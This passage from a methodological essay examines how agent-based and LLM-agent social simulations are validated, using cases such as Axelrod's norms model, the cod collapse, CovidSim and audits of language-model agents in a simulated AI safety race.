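Their target was a small model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod of how culture spreads. Each site on a square grid has several attributes, such as dress or language. There are typically five, each with fifteen possible values. The program picks a site and one of its neighbours at random, and the more attributes they share, the more likely the site is to copy another one from that neighbour. The run ends when every pair of neighbours has either all attributes in common or none, and the modeller counts the cultural regions that remain. The other model, Sugarscape, had more than ten times as many lines of code, and its agents also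 moved, ate, traded and fought. The team switched most of this off, added Axelrod's copying rule and compared the two models at twelve settings.

Eleven of the comparisons matched statistically, but on the 20 × 20 grid Axelrod's model left 16.25 regions on average and Sugarscape only 9.23. The cause was a difference in the order in which agents acted, which the team had noticed beforehand but thought too small to matter. Sugarscape let every agent act once, in random order, before any agent acted again. Axelrod's program drew a new agent at random each time, so some acted twice while others waited. When Sugarscape was changed to draw agents the same way, the discrepancy disappeared. An LLM simulation also has to call its agents in some order, and few readers would think to ask what that order is.

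Axtell and colleagues distinguish three degrees of agreement. Numerical identity can't be expected of most models that involve chance. Distributional equivalence means that the results are statistically indistinguishable, and relational equivalence means that the models show the same relationships, for example that the number of regions first rises and then falls as the grid grows. The two models had relational equivalence even before the fix. This weaker standard would be enough for Dave and colleagues, who claim only the direction and ranking of effects. Axtell and colleagues also point out an awkward incentive. Statistical tests rarely detect a difference when there are few runs, so researchers who do fewer runs are more likely to find two models "equivalent".

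The work took about 60 hours and produced a result beyond the comparison. After aligning the models, the team let the agents move around, and the average number of surviving cultures fell from about 20 to 1.1, which showed that the diversity in Axelrod's model depended on agents staying in place.

### Describing a model so that others can rebuild it

Axelrod's culture model can be described in a few paragraphs, yet the team still had to meet him to clear up ambiguities in his text. The ODD (overview, design concepts and details) protocol, which Volker Grimm and other ecologists introduced in 2006, is a standard outline for model descriptions, meant to prevent such ambiguities. The overview gives the model's purpose, its entities and their variables, and the order in which things happen. The design concepts include what agents can sense, how they adapt and where chance comes in. The details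 give the starting values, the input data and every sub-model, in enough depth for someone else to program them. Because the outline is always the same, readers can see what a description leaves out.

The details reported for an LLM simulation would have to include the full prompts, the exact model version and sampling settings, the contents of each agent's memory, and how the program handles a reply it can't parse. That last detail is easy to leave out of a paper.

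### Axelrod's norms

Axelrod also published a model of social norms in 1986, and its later history shows how misleading a few short runs can be. He used it to study whether a group can keep up a norm of cooperation when agents lose points by punishing violators. Each of twenty agents can defect, which earns it 3 points and takes 1 point from every other agent. An agent that sees the defection may punish the defector, which takes 2 points from the punisher and 9 from the defector. Agents differ in boldness (how readily they defect) and vengefulness (how readily they punish). After every four rounds, the more successful agents leave more copies of themselves, with occasional random mutations.

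Agents lose points when they punish defectors, so the norm tends to collapse. Axelrod therefore added metanorms, under which agents also punish anyone who sees a defection and does not punish it. He ran this version five times, for 100 generations each, and the norm became established every time. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defections if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

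Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the model and ran it 1,000 times for a million generations each. After 100 generations, their results matched Axelrod's. Over the longer period the norm usually collapsed, and they showed mathematically that the starting conditions don't affect the long-run outcome. When hardly anyone defects, others are unlikely to see the few defections that still occur, so an agent that fails to punish them is rarely caught either. Vengefulness then declines until bold agents can defect unpunished.

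Other changes mattered too:

- Dividing the costs and penalties of the metanorm by ten made the norm collapse quickly. Galan and Izquierdo think the smaller values are more realistic. In the original, an agent could gain at most 3 points per round by defecting but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others.
- Cutting the mutation rate from 1% to 0.1% brought the collapse forward and made it more lasting.
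- Axelrod's paper doesn't say exactly how the program keeps the population at twenty, and his general idea, that successful agents reproduce more, allows several selection rules. Under one of them, the long-run chance of finding the norm in ruins was close to one.
- Raising the reward for defecting from 3 to 10 made the norm hold in almost every run. With more defections to see, agents that neglected to punish were caught more often.

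Nobody could have run a million generations in 1986, and Galan and Izquierdo say they don't mean their work as a criticism. Catching the problem required longer runs, more of them, and a sensitivity analysis of the payoffs and the selection rule. The long run may still matter even though no real society stays the same for a million generations. Galan and Izquierdo point out that nobody has said how much real time a generation represents, so 100 generations can't be assumed to be the relevant period. The same applies to an LLM simulation whose agents play ten rounds of a "race".

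### The cod that were not there

On 2 July 1992, Canada's fisheries minister stopped all cod fishing off the north-east coast of Newfoundland and Labrador, and 30,000 people lost their jobs. *Using Agent-Based Modelling to Inform Policy* (Edmonds and ní Aodha, 2019) uses the case as a warning. The models involved were mathematical estimates of the fish stock, but an agent-based model might mislead policymakers in the same way. For much of the 1980s the models showed a growing stock, and investment in the fishery continued. Inshore fishermen's repeated complaints that something was wrong led to several commissions, but these relied on the same estimates. In 1989 the fisheries department revised its models and found that it might have overestimated the stock by as much as a factor of two. An official review later described the scientists as "lulled by false data signals" and overconfident in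 their predictions.

The fishermen's reports were in effect a second pattern that the models failed to match, but officials did not use them to test the models. If officials had regularly compared each forecast with later evidence from outside the model, including inshore catches, they would have had a better chance of finding the error early. More mathematical sophistication would not have helped, and Edmonds and ní Aodha think the increasingly intricate models had diverged from the real fishery.

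They list ten pitfalls of using models for policy, three of which fit this case well. A model can displace evidence that isn't numerical, it can give officials a false sense of security, and people may take its wide use as proof of its quality. The last pitfall is worse for agent-based models because they contain so many assumptions that it is hard to tell when someone is using one outside the conditions it was built for.

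Edmonds and ní Aodha also argue against using agent-based models to predict the effects of policies at all, and Edmonds knows of no case in which one has predicted reliably. They would instead use the models to find ways a policy could go wrong. As an example, they built an artificial ecosystem of evolving plant and fish species and ran it 20 times at each level of fishing. The average catch was highest at 50 fish per time step, but at every level above 30, at least one run ended with no fish left. An official who saw only the averages would choose a policy that sometimes destroys the fishery. They don't claim that real seas behave like this, but the example is a good reason to report the worst runs of an AI governance simulation alongside the mean.

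### CovidSim

CovidSim, an epidemic model from Imperial College London, simulates individual people who infect one another in households, schools, universities and workplaces. In March 2020 its results helped shift British policy towards suppressing the coronavirus. The model has 940 input parameters, and nobody knew the exact values of many.

In 2021, researchers from outside the Imperial team published an analysis measuring how much this mattered. With advice from the model's developers, they tried out 60 of the parameters, narrowed these to 19, and varied the 19 together in 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios. An average uncertainty of about 20% in the inputs became 61% in the predicted deaths in the scenario with stricter controls, and 39% in the other. Imperial's original figure for the stricter scenario was 8,700 deaths. The average across the new runs was almost double that, and some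 unlikely combinations of inputs gave five or six times as many. Three parameters accounted for about half of the variation in one scenario and two thirds in the other: how well social distancing works, how soon the isolation of cases begins, and how long an infected person takes to become infectious.

A global sensitivity analysis before publication would have replaced a single number with a range and shown which three quantities to measure first. This would not have been enough, because in both scenarios the simulated epidemic started too slowly and the real death counts did not fit the ranges well. Varying the parameters can't correct a wrong starting date or add a missing process, and only a comparison with the deaths as they came in could have exposed these errors. However, the main message of Imperial's report was that the government would have to combine several measures and that doing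 nothing would be disastrous. The later analysis did not dispute this, and the report had not claimed to forecast the death toll.

### What language models ease and what they make worse

Language models partly answer the old complaint that simulated people are too simple, and modellers who use them don't have to invent a rule for each case. But Larooij and Törnberg's review gives a much less encouraging picture of the evidence.

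Larooij and Törnberg searched a large database of publications in March 2025, followed up the reference lists, and kept 35 studies in which LLM agents interact and are meant to reproduce human social behaviour. Of these, 22 relied mainly on subjective validation, and 15 used no other kind. Some researchers asked experts or paid online workers whether the agents seemed believable, and others pointed out that the results resembled some well-known social pattern. A few asked a language model to judge, which is circular. Most of the studies reported a single run. About half made some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg count as progress over earlier agent-based models, but the comparison often didn't test what the simulation was meant to show. For example, evidence that simulated posts are written in a realistic style does little to validate a simulation of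 how an algorithm affects sharing on social media.

The objective comparisons also revealed differences that judges of believability tended to miss. LLM agents wrote longer, more polite and more articulate messages than people do. In one simulation modelled on Reddit, they conformed to the group more strongly than human users did.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these simulations lack the strengths of two older kinds of model. Schelling's segregation model was simple enough for anyone to trace how its result came about. Other modellers built detailed models closely tied to data. Simulations with LLM agents are too opaque for the first approach and, so far, too poorly calibrated for the second, so they seem able to contribute neither theory nor findings. Larooij and Törnberg suggest using them early on, to try out ideas. This verdict is harsh for a young field and rests on one person's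 classification of the studies, many of them preprints. It fairly describes the evidence they found, but it doesn't rule out that a well-tested simulation could do better.

Several of the remedies have also become harder to apply. Held-out data are less reliable because the language model may have been trained on them. If a simulation reproduces a pattern from social psychology, the agents may be repeating textbook accounts of it. Fourteen of the 35 studies used resemblance to known patterns as a main form of validation. A safer test would use events from after the model's training, or unpublished data.

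Cost is another obstacle. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of a modest simulation in which 100 agents each interact ten times per step for 100 steps, which takes 100,000 calls to the language model. At June 2025 prices, one run cost $5 with a very cheap model and $100 with a better one. A sensitivity analysis of only two parameters, with ten values each and ten repetitions, needs 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 or $100,000 (the review gives half a million dollars for the better model, which appears to be a slip). Repeating the main experiment of Galan and Izquierdo with LLM agents would require 80 billion decisions on whether to defect. These would cost about $4 million at the cheaper price, not counting decisions about punishment. Even as prices fall, researchers will probably still be tempted to stop after one good run.

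Independent replication is also harder, because a company can withdraw the language model on which a result depends. Separate experiments are needed to test whether results still hold when the model or wording changes.

To limit the language model's role, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, favour hybrids, in which an ordinary agent-based model simulates the environment and the language model makes only certain decisions. Li, Das and Shirado's campus evacuation simulation works this way. Hybrids are easier to inspect and cheaper to run, but they risk what Taillandier and colleagues call physics washing, where a rigorous environment makes unvalidated agents seem credible. For example, a stadium simulation could model every collision correctly but still send families to the wrong exits.

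### Why believable agents are not enough

Suppose ten AI companies are deciding whether to sign a safety pledge. The first signs whatever the others do, the second signs once one company has signed, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, which waits for nine. All ten sign. Now suppose they are simulated with LLM agents that match the companies perfectly, except that the second agent waits for two signatures instead of one. Only the first agent signs, so the simulation predicts one signature instead of ten. A small difference in one agent can change the outcome for the whole group, a point the sociologist Mark Granovetter made about riots in 1978.

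So evidence about single agents, however good, can't stand in for evidence about the group. Believable conversation is even weaker evidence. Taillandier and colleagues cite a test in which judges talked to a person and a machine and had to pick out the person. They chose the language model GPT-4.5 73% of the time. A perfect imitation would be chosen about 50% of the time, so the judges were evidently responding to something other than likeness to a human. Taillandier and colleagues use the term "Fluency Fallacy" for mistaking fluent text for a faithful model of how people decide. They also warn that flaws that look minor in one agent can grow in a crowd. For example, if every agent drifts towards the same reasonable, agreeable character, the simulated society may reach a consensus that real people would not. They treat this as a risk to test for in each simulation.

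*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) adds that equifinality also exists inside each agent, because many different decision rules can produce equally plausible text. In the earlier example, a small company's agent could write a sensible memo about "staying in line with the industry" under either rule, so a reader could not tell from the memo what the agent would do when the leader's spending doubles.

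They also argue that group outcomes often depend less on what agents say to one another than on who sees which information, what is allowed and what gets punished. A simulation made up mainly of conversation may be unable to represent a policy that works by changing these conditions. Its designers might add "audits are now more frequent" to the prompt when they should change how often audits happen, and they would then measure how the agents react to that sentence instead of to the audits.

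Much of this goes unnoticed because of how researchers present their results. According to Li and Tao, much of the literature offers a few selected transcripts as evidence of realism, with little about how runs differ. If a researcher prints only the most lifelike of twenty runs, readers can't tell whether the other nineteen ended the same way. A newer language model that writes better will also make the transcripts look more realistic, even if its decisions are no closer to those real people would make. Transcripts are useful for finding faults, such as an agent that misreads its budget. But they are close to worthless as evidence for a collective result unless the researcher also reports the outcome of every run and explains how she chose the ones she quotes.

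Taillandier and colleagues propose a further test for simulations that use LLM agents to explain a group outcome. The simulation should explain more than a version whose agents follow simple, hand-written rules. This is easy to try because rule-based agents take very little compute to run. If they produce the same outcome, the language model was not needed to explain it. Otherwise, the researcher has two rival models and has to look for a real-world pattern that only one of them can match.

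## Whether the agents follow the rules of the simulated race

A traditional agent can't misunderstand the rules of its game because they are part of the program. An LLM agent reads the rules as text each time it chooses a move. It may overlook a rule, lose track of the score or make an arithmetic mistake, and its reply will still look like a legal move. The two-company race that Pham and colleagues use is small enough to work out by hand, so it is a good example of what an agent has to get right.

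### The race in full

The game comes from an experiment with people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 volunteers online, and 340 of them finished. Each played a company in a race for technological supremacy and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round, without knowing what the rival was choosing. Besides the 1 or 1.5 steps of progress, each round pays a small amount that depends on both choices:

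| Own choice | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

All four numbers come from dividing a benefit of 4 between the companies in proportion to their speed, then subtracting a cost of 1 from any company that plays Safe. If one plays Safe and the other Unsafe, the Safe company gets 1.6, which leaves 0.6 after the cost, and the Unsafe company gets 2.4. Within a single round, a company therefore always earns more by playing Unsafe.

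The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. If the companies are tied at the end, they split the prize of 100 and both risk the setback that otherwise threatens only the winner. As before, a company's probability of a setback is its share of Unsafe rounds times the maximum risk, or risk cap, which is 0.10, 0.60 or 0.90 depending on the version of the game.

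Suppose the race ends after five rounds. Two companies that always play Safe each earn 5 from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, for a total of 55. A company that always plays Unsafe against an always-Safe rival finishes ahead by 7.5 to 5, earns 12 from the rounds and wins the full prize of 100. With the cap at 0.60, it keeps this 112 with a probability of 0.4, so it can expect 44.8. With the cap at 0.10, it can expect 100.8.

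| Expected earnings over five rounds | Cap 0.10 | Cap 0.60 | Cap 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe, against always Safe | 55.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| Always Unsafe, against always Safe | 100.8 | 44.8 | 11.2 |
| Always Unsafe, against always Unsafe | 54.0 | 24.0 | 6.0 |
| Always Safe, against always Unsafe | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Unsafe once, against always Safe | 104.3 | 93.6 | 87.2 |

With the cap at 0.60, always playing Safe does better than always playing Unsafe if the rival plays Safe, but worse if the rival plays Unsafe. The last row is less obvious. One Unsafe round gives the company a lead of half a step, which is enough to win against a rival that never reacts, at a setback risk of only 12%. But if the rival copies the company's previous move, it draws level in the second round. A company that plays Unsafe in the first round and Safe afterwards can then expect only 49.3, less than if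 it had played Safe throughout. To choose well, an agent needs to know the score and how many Unsafe rounds it has played, and to have some idea of how the rival will respond.

### A wrong sum behind a sensible memo

Suppose an agent faces an always-Safe rival with the cap at 0.60 and wrongly believes that a setback would cost it the round payoffs but not the prize. It therefore values always playing Unsafe at 104.8 (the prize plus 40% of 12) instead of 44.8, and writes: "Leadership is worth far more than anything we stand to lose, so we accept a controlled amount of risk." Real executives talk like this, so a reader would have to redo the calculation to notice that the agent has chosen a strategy worth 44.8 over one worth 55.

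An error about the score can be even more misleading. Suppose a company has played Unsafe three times and then Safe, while its rival has played Safe, Safe, Unsafe, Safe. The company leads by 5.5 to 4.5 and will still lead after the next round, whatever the rival does. The company's agent miscounts, believes it is half a step behind, and plays Unsafe to keep the rival from pulling further ahead. If the rival plays Safe and the race ends after that round, Unsafe has an expected value of 57.3, compared with 69.6 for Safe.

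Fernández Domingos and Han found that people who had fallen behind tended to choose Unsafe more often. A researcher who knew this would probably read the agent's memo as another case of the fear of falling behind, even though the company was in the lead.

Mistakes like these also have lasting effects. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of how AI agents fail at long tasks, describes small early errors that stay in an agent's working record. The agent reuses them in later steps as if they were correct, so its output is internally consistent but wrong. In the race, a mistaken choice also changes the real score and may provoke the rival, so it affects the starting position in every later round.

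### Testing the program, then the agent

Fernández Domingos and Han required participants to pass a comprehension test within five attempts before the race, and 27 people failed. During play, the screen showed both companies' previous choices, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. The game's arithmetic is still easy to get wrong. The instructions gave the average length of a race as ten rounds, and the researchers noticed only when analysing the data that it should have been nine.

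Pham and colleagues wanted a similar gate for language models, and they began with the game engine, the program that applies the rules. It gives both agents the same description of the state and keeps their replies hidden until both have answered. It works out progress, payoffs and setbacks itself, so an agent can't change the score by what it writes. It also saves every prompt, reply, retry and random seed. If it can't read a reply, it substitutes an action, and because this affects all later rounds, the researchers mark the whole race as contaminated. Anyone rebuilding the engine could test it against the table of expected earnings. If two always-Safe companies don't end a five-round race with 55 each, the program has a bug, and its results wouldn't be reliable evidence of how the language model behaves.

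To test the agent itself, they wrote 41 short questions and varied the wording, the order of the answer options and whether the prompt included a calculator's result. This produced 685 answers from one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows the results by task, illustrated with the four-round example above.

| Task | What it would mean in the example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a rule | Unsafe adds 1.5 steps | 97.4% |
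| Look up a round's payoff | Unsafe against Safe pays 2.4 | 100.0% |
| Reconstruct the state | The company leads by 5.5 to 4.5 | 37.0% |
| Update the state | If both now play Safe, it leads by 6.5 to 5.5 | 22.2% |
| Score the end of the race | If the race ends there, it wins the prize of 100 | 53.3% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | Playing Safe is worth 69.6 | 16.7% |

A researcher who asked only the first two kinds of question would have concluded that the model understood the game almost perfectly. The overall score of 59.1% isn't much more informative, since it depends on how many questions of each kind are in the test. The low scores are also less precise than 685 answers might suggest, because there were only 41 questions across six tasks, or about seven per task. Rewording the questions changed the model's answer to 12 of the 41. For three of those, all about the state or the final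 score, it also changed whether the answer was correct.

The model followed the required one-line format in only 32.1% of its answers, although the researchers' program could extract a value from every answer. Format and understanding need separate scores, because a model may give the right number in the wrong format. A correctly formatted wrong number is more dangerous, because it goes straight into the game.

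When the prompt included a verified calculator result, accuracy rose from 52.1% to 75.6%. The model still got about a quarter of the questions wrong, so it evidently had trouble using numbers correctly as well as calculating them.

### When help and neutral labels change the play

Pham and colleagues then tested whether help with the arithmetic also changes what agents do. In 30 races, the prompt included a "decision card" with four rows, one for each combination of the two companies' choices. Each row listed the agent's payoff, progress and risk for the current round. Another 30 races of the same lengths had no card. The card did not show the rival's move or when the race would end.

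Agents with the card played Unsafe in 60.8% of their decisions, compared with 52.0% without it. Only 3.3% of first-round choices differed, so most of the difference arose in later rounds, as the races diverged. The uncertainty ranges overlap (51.2 to 67.9% with the card and 48.0 to 55.9% without), so the size of the effect is unclear. Average earnings were similar, at 42.2 with the card and 42.8 without. One possible reason for the shift is that a card about the current round always shows the higher payoff next to Unsafe, while the danger of losing the prize matters only at the end.

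They also replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q and described the game through eight different stories. Neither change should affect an agent that understands the game. When P stood for Safe, agents played differently in six of the stories than in an abstract version of the game, by up to 34 percentage points over a whole race. All of those differences disappeared when Q stood for Safe.

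The model had failed the comprehension check for this version. It updated the state correctly in 12.5% of cases and scored the end of the race correctly in 17.2%. The researchers had also switched the letters between repetitions in a way that didn't fully separate the effect of the letters from the effect of the repetition. They therefore report the result as prompt-sensitive output, not as evidence that stories influence the model's strategy.

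In the same experiment, the language model never played Unsafe at any risk cap when the game was about a technology race. Without the comprehension check, a researcher could have reported that the simulated AI company was cautious. But in an evolutionary model of the game, in which successful strategies spread, almost everyone plays Unsafe at caps of 0.10 and 0.60 and almost no one does at 0.90. The agent's choices didn't change with the risk at all, and the failed check was good evidence that it couldn't follow the score.

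### What newer models can do

The audit's main limit is that it covers only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already small and old when Pham and colleagues published their results in August 2026. The results show why a check is needed, but they don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform. The rest of the study compares people with seven newer models, including Claude Opus 5, in the same race. Pham and colleagues audited none of these models, even though they treat the audit as a precondition for interpreting an agent's choices.

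In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers tested five newer models in a different game. Six agents start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a disaster may wipe out whatever they have kept. The models answered all 3,600 questions about the rules correctly. The researchers then asked them whether contributing 2 every round and reaching the target would leave an agent with more units on average than contributing nothing and missing it. The right answer depends on the probability of disaster. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right every time, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 99% of the time, GPT-5.6 Luna 84%, Grok 4.20 46% and Qwen3-235B 33%.

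Surprisingly, knowing the right answer made no visible difference to how the first three played. When the risk of disaster was 10%, they nearly always answered that contributing nothing earns more, yet they contributed 20.1 units on average, compared with 20.3 when the risk was 90%.

The agents may still have understood the game. The prompt gave players no goal, and a very cautious player might contribute even at a low risk. Huynh and colleagues therefore also tried a risk of zero, where contributing only loses money. Claude Haiku 4.5 still contributed 18.0 units under a neutrally worded prompt, but only 0.3 when told that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". With the same sentence and a risk of 10%, it contributed 19.8. So the lack of a stated goal explains part of the gap between the agents' answers and their play, but apparently not all of it.

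The prompt listed every past contribution but not the running total, so this game also tested whether agents could add up the contributions. When the pool was already full before the last round, 89% of Claude Haiku 4.5's agents contributed nothing more, compared with 12% when it was not yet full. The total can evidently be worked out from the history. Grok 4.20's groups filled the pool after about seven rounds, and each agent then put in another 13 units for no benefit. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that arithmetic errors may explain some of this waste.

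*Indirect tipping* (2026), a separate study of AI agent populations, found a milder version of the pattern seen in Pham and colleagues' audit. Its four models answered nearly all questions about the rules correctly, but their accuracy ranged from 68% to 97% when they had to count how often a player had chosen a given action.

These are mostly the cheaper models that a researcher might run by the hundred. Stronger models can handle far more complicated games if they are allowed to write code. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026), models such as Opus 5.5 wrote programs to play twelve competitive games. In six of the games, the best of these programs beat every human-made program on a fixed leaderboard. The six games where none came first tended to have longer rules. A model that can do this would very probably pass the audit of the AI race. But an agent in a simulation usually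 gets one prompt and no chance to write or test code, and simulations need so many calls that researchers have a strong reason to choose a cheap model. Asking a few hundred short questions costs very little compared with running the simulation, so there is no good reason to skip them.

### Long games

Errors accumulate as a simulation gets longer. The race lasts only nine rounds, but the market simulation of Dave and colleagues runs for forty months. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and each step depends on the last, it has about a two-in-three chance of completing forty steps without a mistake. For 196 steps, the chance falls to about one in seven.

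Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested exactly 196 steps. They had gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model, compute MD5, a standard function that turns any text into a fixed-length code. The model called a tool for each calculation and had to carry four large numbers from one call to the next. Of the 34 runs that finished on one provider's servers, 21 ended with the right code, which is much better than one might expect from the simple calculation. However, another 71 runs there never produced an answer, some because the researchers stopped them during development. In the failed runs, the tools calculated correctly, but the model passed them a wrong number.

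The model writes out its reasoning before each call, and its success depended heavily on whether the program sent that reasoning back with the next prompt. When Pai and Xian dropped the reasoning, the success rate collapsed. Moving the same text into the visible part of the model's messages didn't help, and those runs usually failed within the first 24 steps. The same model could therefore pass an audit under one setting and lose track of the game under the other, so the audit has to use the settings of the actual simulation.

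Stronger models have related problems in more realistic work. In long sessions of data analysis, *LongDS-Bench* (2026) attributed 52% of GPT-5.4's errors and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's to the length of the task. Forgetting earlier information was one of the rarer causes. More often, the model worked from a wrong intermediate result or continued from the wrong version of the data.

### Leaving the score to the program

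The obvious remedy is to let the program handle everything that has a definite answer. The program keeps the score, checks that moves are legal, applies the rules and writes the correct state into each prompt, while the language model only chooses moves. The engine of the AI race already works this way, and so does the market simulation of Dave and colleagues.

There is good evidence that this stops errors from building up. *Debugging code world models* (2026) tested a model trained to predict, step by step, what a computer program will do. When the model generated its own commands, it became unreliable after 64 steps, mainly because it produced a wrong command and based later predictions on it. When it was given the correct command at every step, it was still 90% accurate after 128 steps. For tasks without a fixed scoring formula, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) proposes a variant in which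 each change of state must pass a separate check before the agent continues.

But a correct score in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got a quarter of its answers wrong even when it was given the calculator's result, and the models in the pool game gave correct answers that had no effect on their play.

The designer also has to decide which calculated figures to show. A card with the current round's payoffs makes Unsafe look better. Expected final earnings, which seem fairer, can't be calculated without assuming how the rival will play. With the cap at 0.60, a single early Unsafe round is worth 93.6 over five rounds against a rival that never reacts and 49.3 against one that copies. Showing either number gives the agent much of the answer to the strategic question. If the aim is to compare agents with human players, the safest choice is to show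 agents what the people saw, which in this game was the progress, earnings and risk so far, but no forecast.

Much of what matters in a richer simulation is hard to store as a number. A program can store a company's budget, but it can't easily store whether a regulator's warning was serious or whether a rival has kept its promises. Agents usually keep track of such things in their own notes. In Dave and colleagues' simulation, an agent that misdescribes a rival's announcement in its March memo will read its own mistake as background in April. A researcher can catch errors that scoring routines miss by comparing a sample of memos with the program's log of what happened, though this is tedious.

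Finally, a researcher can test an agent's choices in a situation where the right choice doesn't depend on what the agent expects its rival to do. Huynh and colleagues did this by setting the risk of disaster to zero. The AI race allows the same test, although Pham and colleagues used no risk cap below 0.10. With the cap at zero, Unsafe is faster, pays more and carries no risk. If an agent told to maximise its earnings still plays Safe, its choice depends on something other than the payoffs, and a researcher can't take its Safe moves at a cap of 0.60 as a response to the risk.

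## Whether results survive changes of wording and model

An agent that gets the rules and the score right may still decide differently when a researcher rewrites its persona prompt as a list. If simulated AI companies are cautious when the prompt is a paragraph and reckless when it is a list, the result is an artefact of the layout. But an agent whose decisions never change is not useful either, because it would not respond to a new law.

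Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel (2026) therefore test for both problems in *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents*. They use "selective robustness" to mean that decisions stay the same when only the presentation changes, and move in the expected direction when the situation changes.

In an experiment by Greiche and colleagues, an agent manages emergency supplies at Hospital A and chooses whether to send a batch to Hospital B or keep it. The payoffs follow the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one version a shared regional arrangement covers both hospitals, and in the other each hospital has its own. The researchers expected more transfers under the shared arrangement. They wrote each version as prose, bullet points, a table and reworded prose, and gave every prompt ten times to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

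With minimal background, Sol's probability of sending the batch under the shared arrangement was 38% for the prose and 95% for the table. When the prompt also explained whom the shortage procedure covered, Sol came close to the ideal. Its answers differed by an average of 3.7 percentage points between the prose and the other formats, and by 85.9 points between the two arrangements. Terra was less consistent. In one version of the local arrangement, its probability of making a transfer was 89.9% for the reworded prose and at most 0.9% for the other three formats, although the rewording did little more than reorder the sentences.

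No independent readers checked that the four formats meant the same thing. The expected direction of the response is also a judgement, because the payoffs were identical under both arrangements and an agent that cared only about points had no reason to respond. Researchers should therefore write down the response they expect, and why, before they see any results.

### One persona in three layouts

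Ye and colleagues tested whether the layout of a persona prompt affects play in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Their persona is a strategic player who wants to maximise long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit and stays competitive. They wrote it as a short paragraph, a bulleted list and a two-column table. For each layout, two copies of the same model, both given that layout, played each other in 30 runs.

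In May 2026 they reported that gpt-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points in claude-haiku-4-5, 36 in gemini-2.5-flash and 1 in deepseek-v3.2. Their October follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, gives the results for all three layouts:

| Change in cooperation, in percentage points | List instead of paragraph | Table instead of paragraph |
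|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| deepseek-v3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

The texts differ slightly in wording as well as layout. The paragraph mentions staying competitive in passing, while the list puts it on its own line, which might encourage defection. But the table uses the same phrases as the list, and gpt-5.2 cooperated in 97% of rounds with the table and 23% with the list, so layout must explain most of the drop in that model. In gemini-2.5-flash, the list and the table had the same effect, so the changed wording could be responsible.

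Other changes mattered less. Describing the choice in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other player, raised gpt-5.2's cooperation by 19 points. Changing how the prompt presented the history of play moved it by at most 6 points.

Testing one agent alone would not have predicted these results. Switching from paragraph to list changed gpt-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating, but by 75 points when two copies played each other. Switching to a table changed it by 59 points against the fixed strategies and only 1 between copies. Ye and colleagues call the spread of a small difference through interaction a butterfly effect, and find that interaction can shrink a difference as well as enlarge it. However, the prompts also differed, which may explain some of the contrast. Agents facing a fixed strategy were told so,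 while the others were told that their opponent was another model with the same kind of prompt.

### A hundred agents and AI regulation

Ye and colleagues' other experiment simulates a social network on which 100 agents discuss whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strongly. Each agent has a short biography and a fixed view on a five-point scale. Over 15 rounds, active agents see recent posts from their neighbours and can post, repost, reply or stay silent. Because the views never change, the experiment can measure who interacts with whom but not whether anyone becomes more extreme.

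One measure is the share of reposts and replies that stay within a group of like-minded agents. The other, stance assortativity, corrects this share for what random mixing would produce:

assortativity = (observed share − expected share) ÷ (1 − expected share)

If 54% of interactions stay within groups and random mixing would give 39%, the result is 0.15 ÷ 0.61, or about 0.25. Zero means random mixing, and 1 means nobody interacts outside their group.

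In the May results for gpt-5.2, the starting network had a large effect. When Ye and colleagues rewired it so that like-minded agents were more often neighbours, assortativity rose from 0.142 to 0.247 and then 0.287. The within-group share rose from 46% to 54% and stayed there. The within-group share was 76% when supporters of regulation held the best-connected positions and 69% when opponents did, but assortativity did not change significantly.

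These changes alter the simulated society, so one would expect them to affect the results. The next table shows how assortativity in gpt-5.2 changed with settings that a designer might choose without much thought.

| Change | May 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being active each round, from 0.3 to 0.5 | Not significant | +0.068 |
| Memory, from 2 rounds to 4 | Not significant | −0.009 (not significant) |
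| Posts shown, from up to 5 to up to 10 | +0.030 | +0.001 (not significant) |
| Persona as prose instead of bullet points | Not tested | −0.194 |

The last row is the most worrying, because changing the layout had a larger effect than the rewiring. The agents chose the same kind of action in 99.7% of matched decisions but replied to or reposted the same author in only 55%. In the other three models, the layout changed assortativity by at most 0.035.

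The two sets of results also differ on which other settings matter. In October, the activity rate (an agent's chance of being active) affected all four models and the length of memory affected three, while the number of posts had hardly any effect. The October analysis compared runs that shared a random seed and corrected for the number of tests, and the May analysis did neither. This may explain part of the disagreement, and random variation may explain the rest. Someone who had read only the May paper would have chosen the number of posts carefully and ignored the activity rate.

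### TRAILS and the Audit Card

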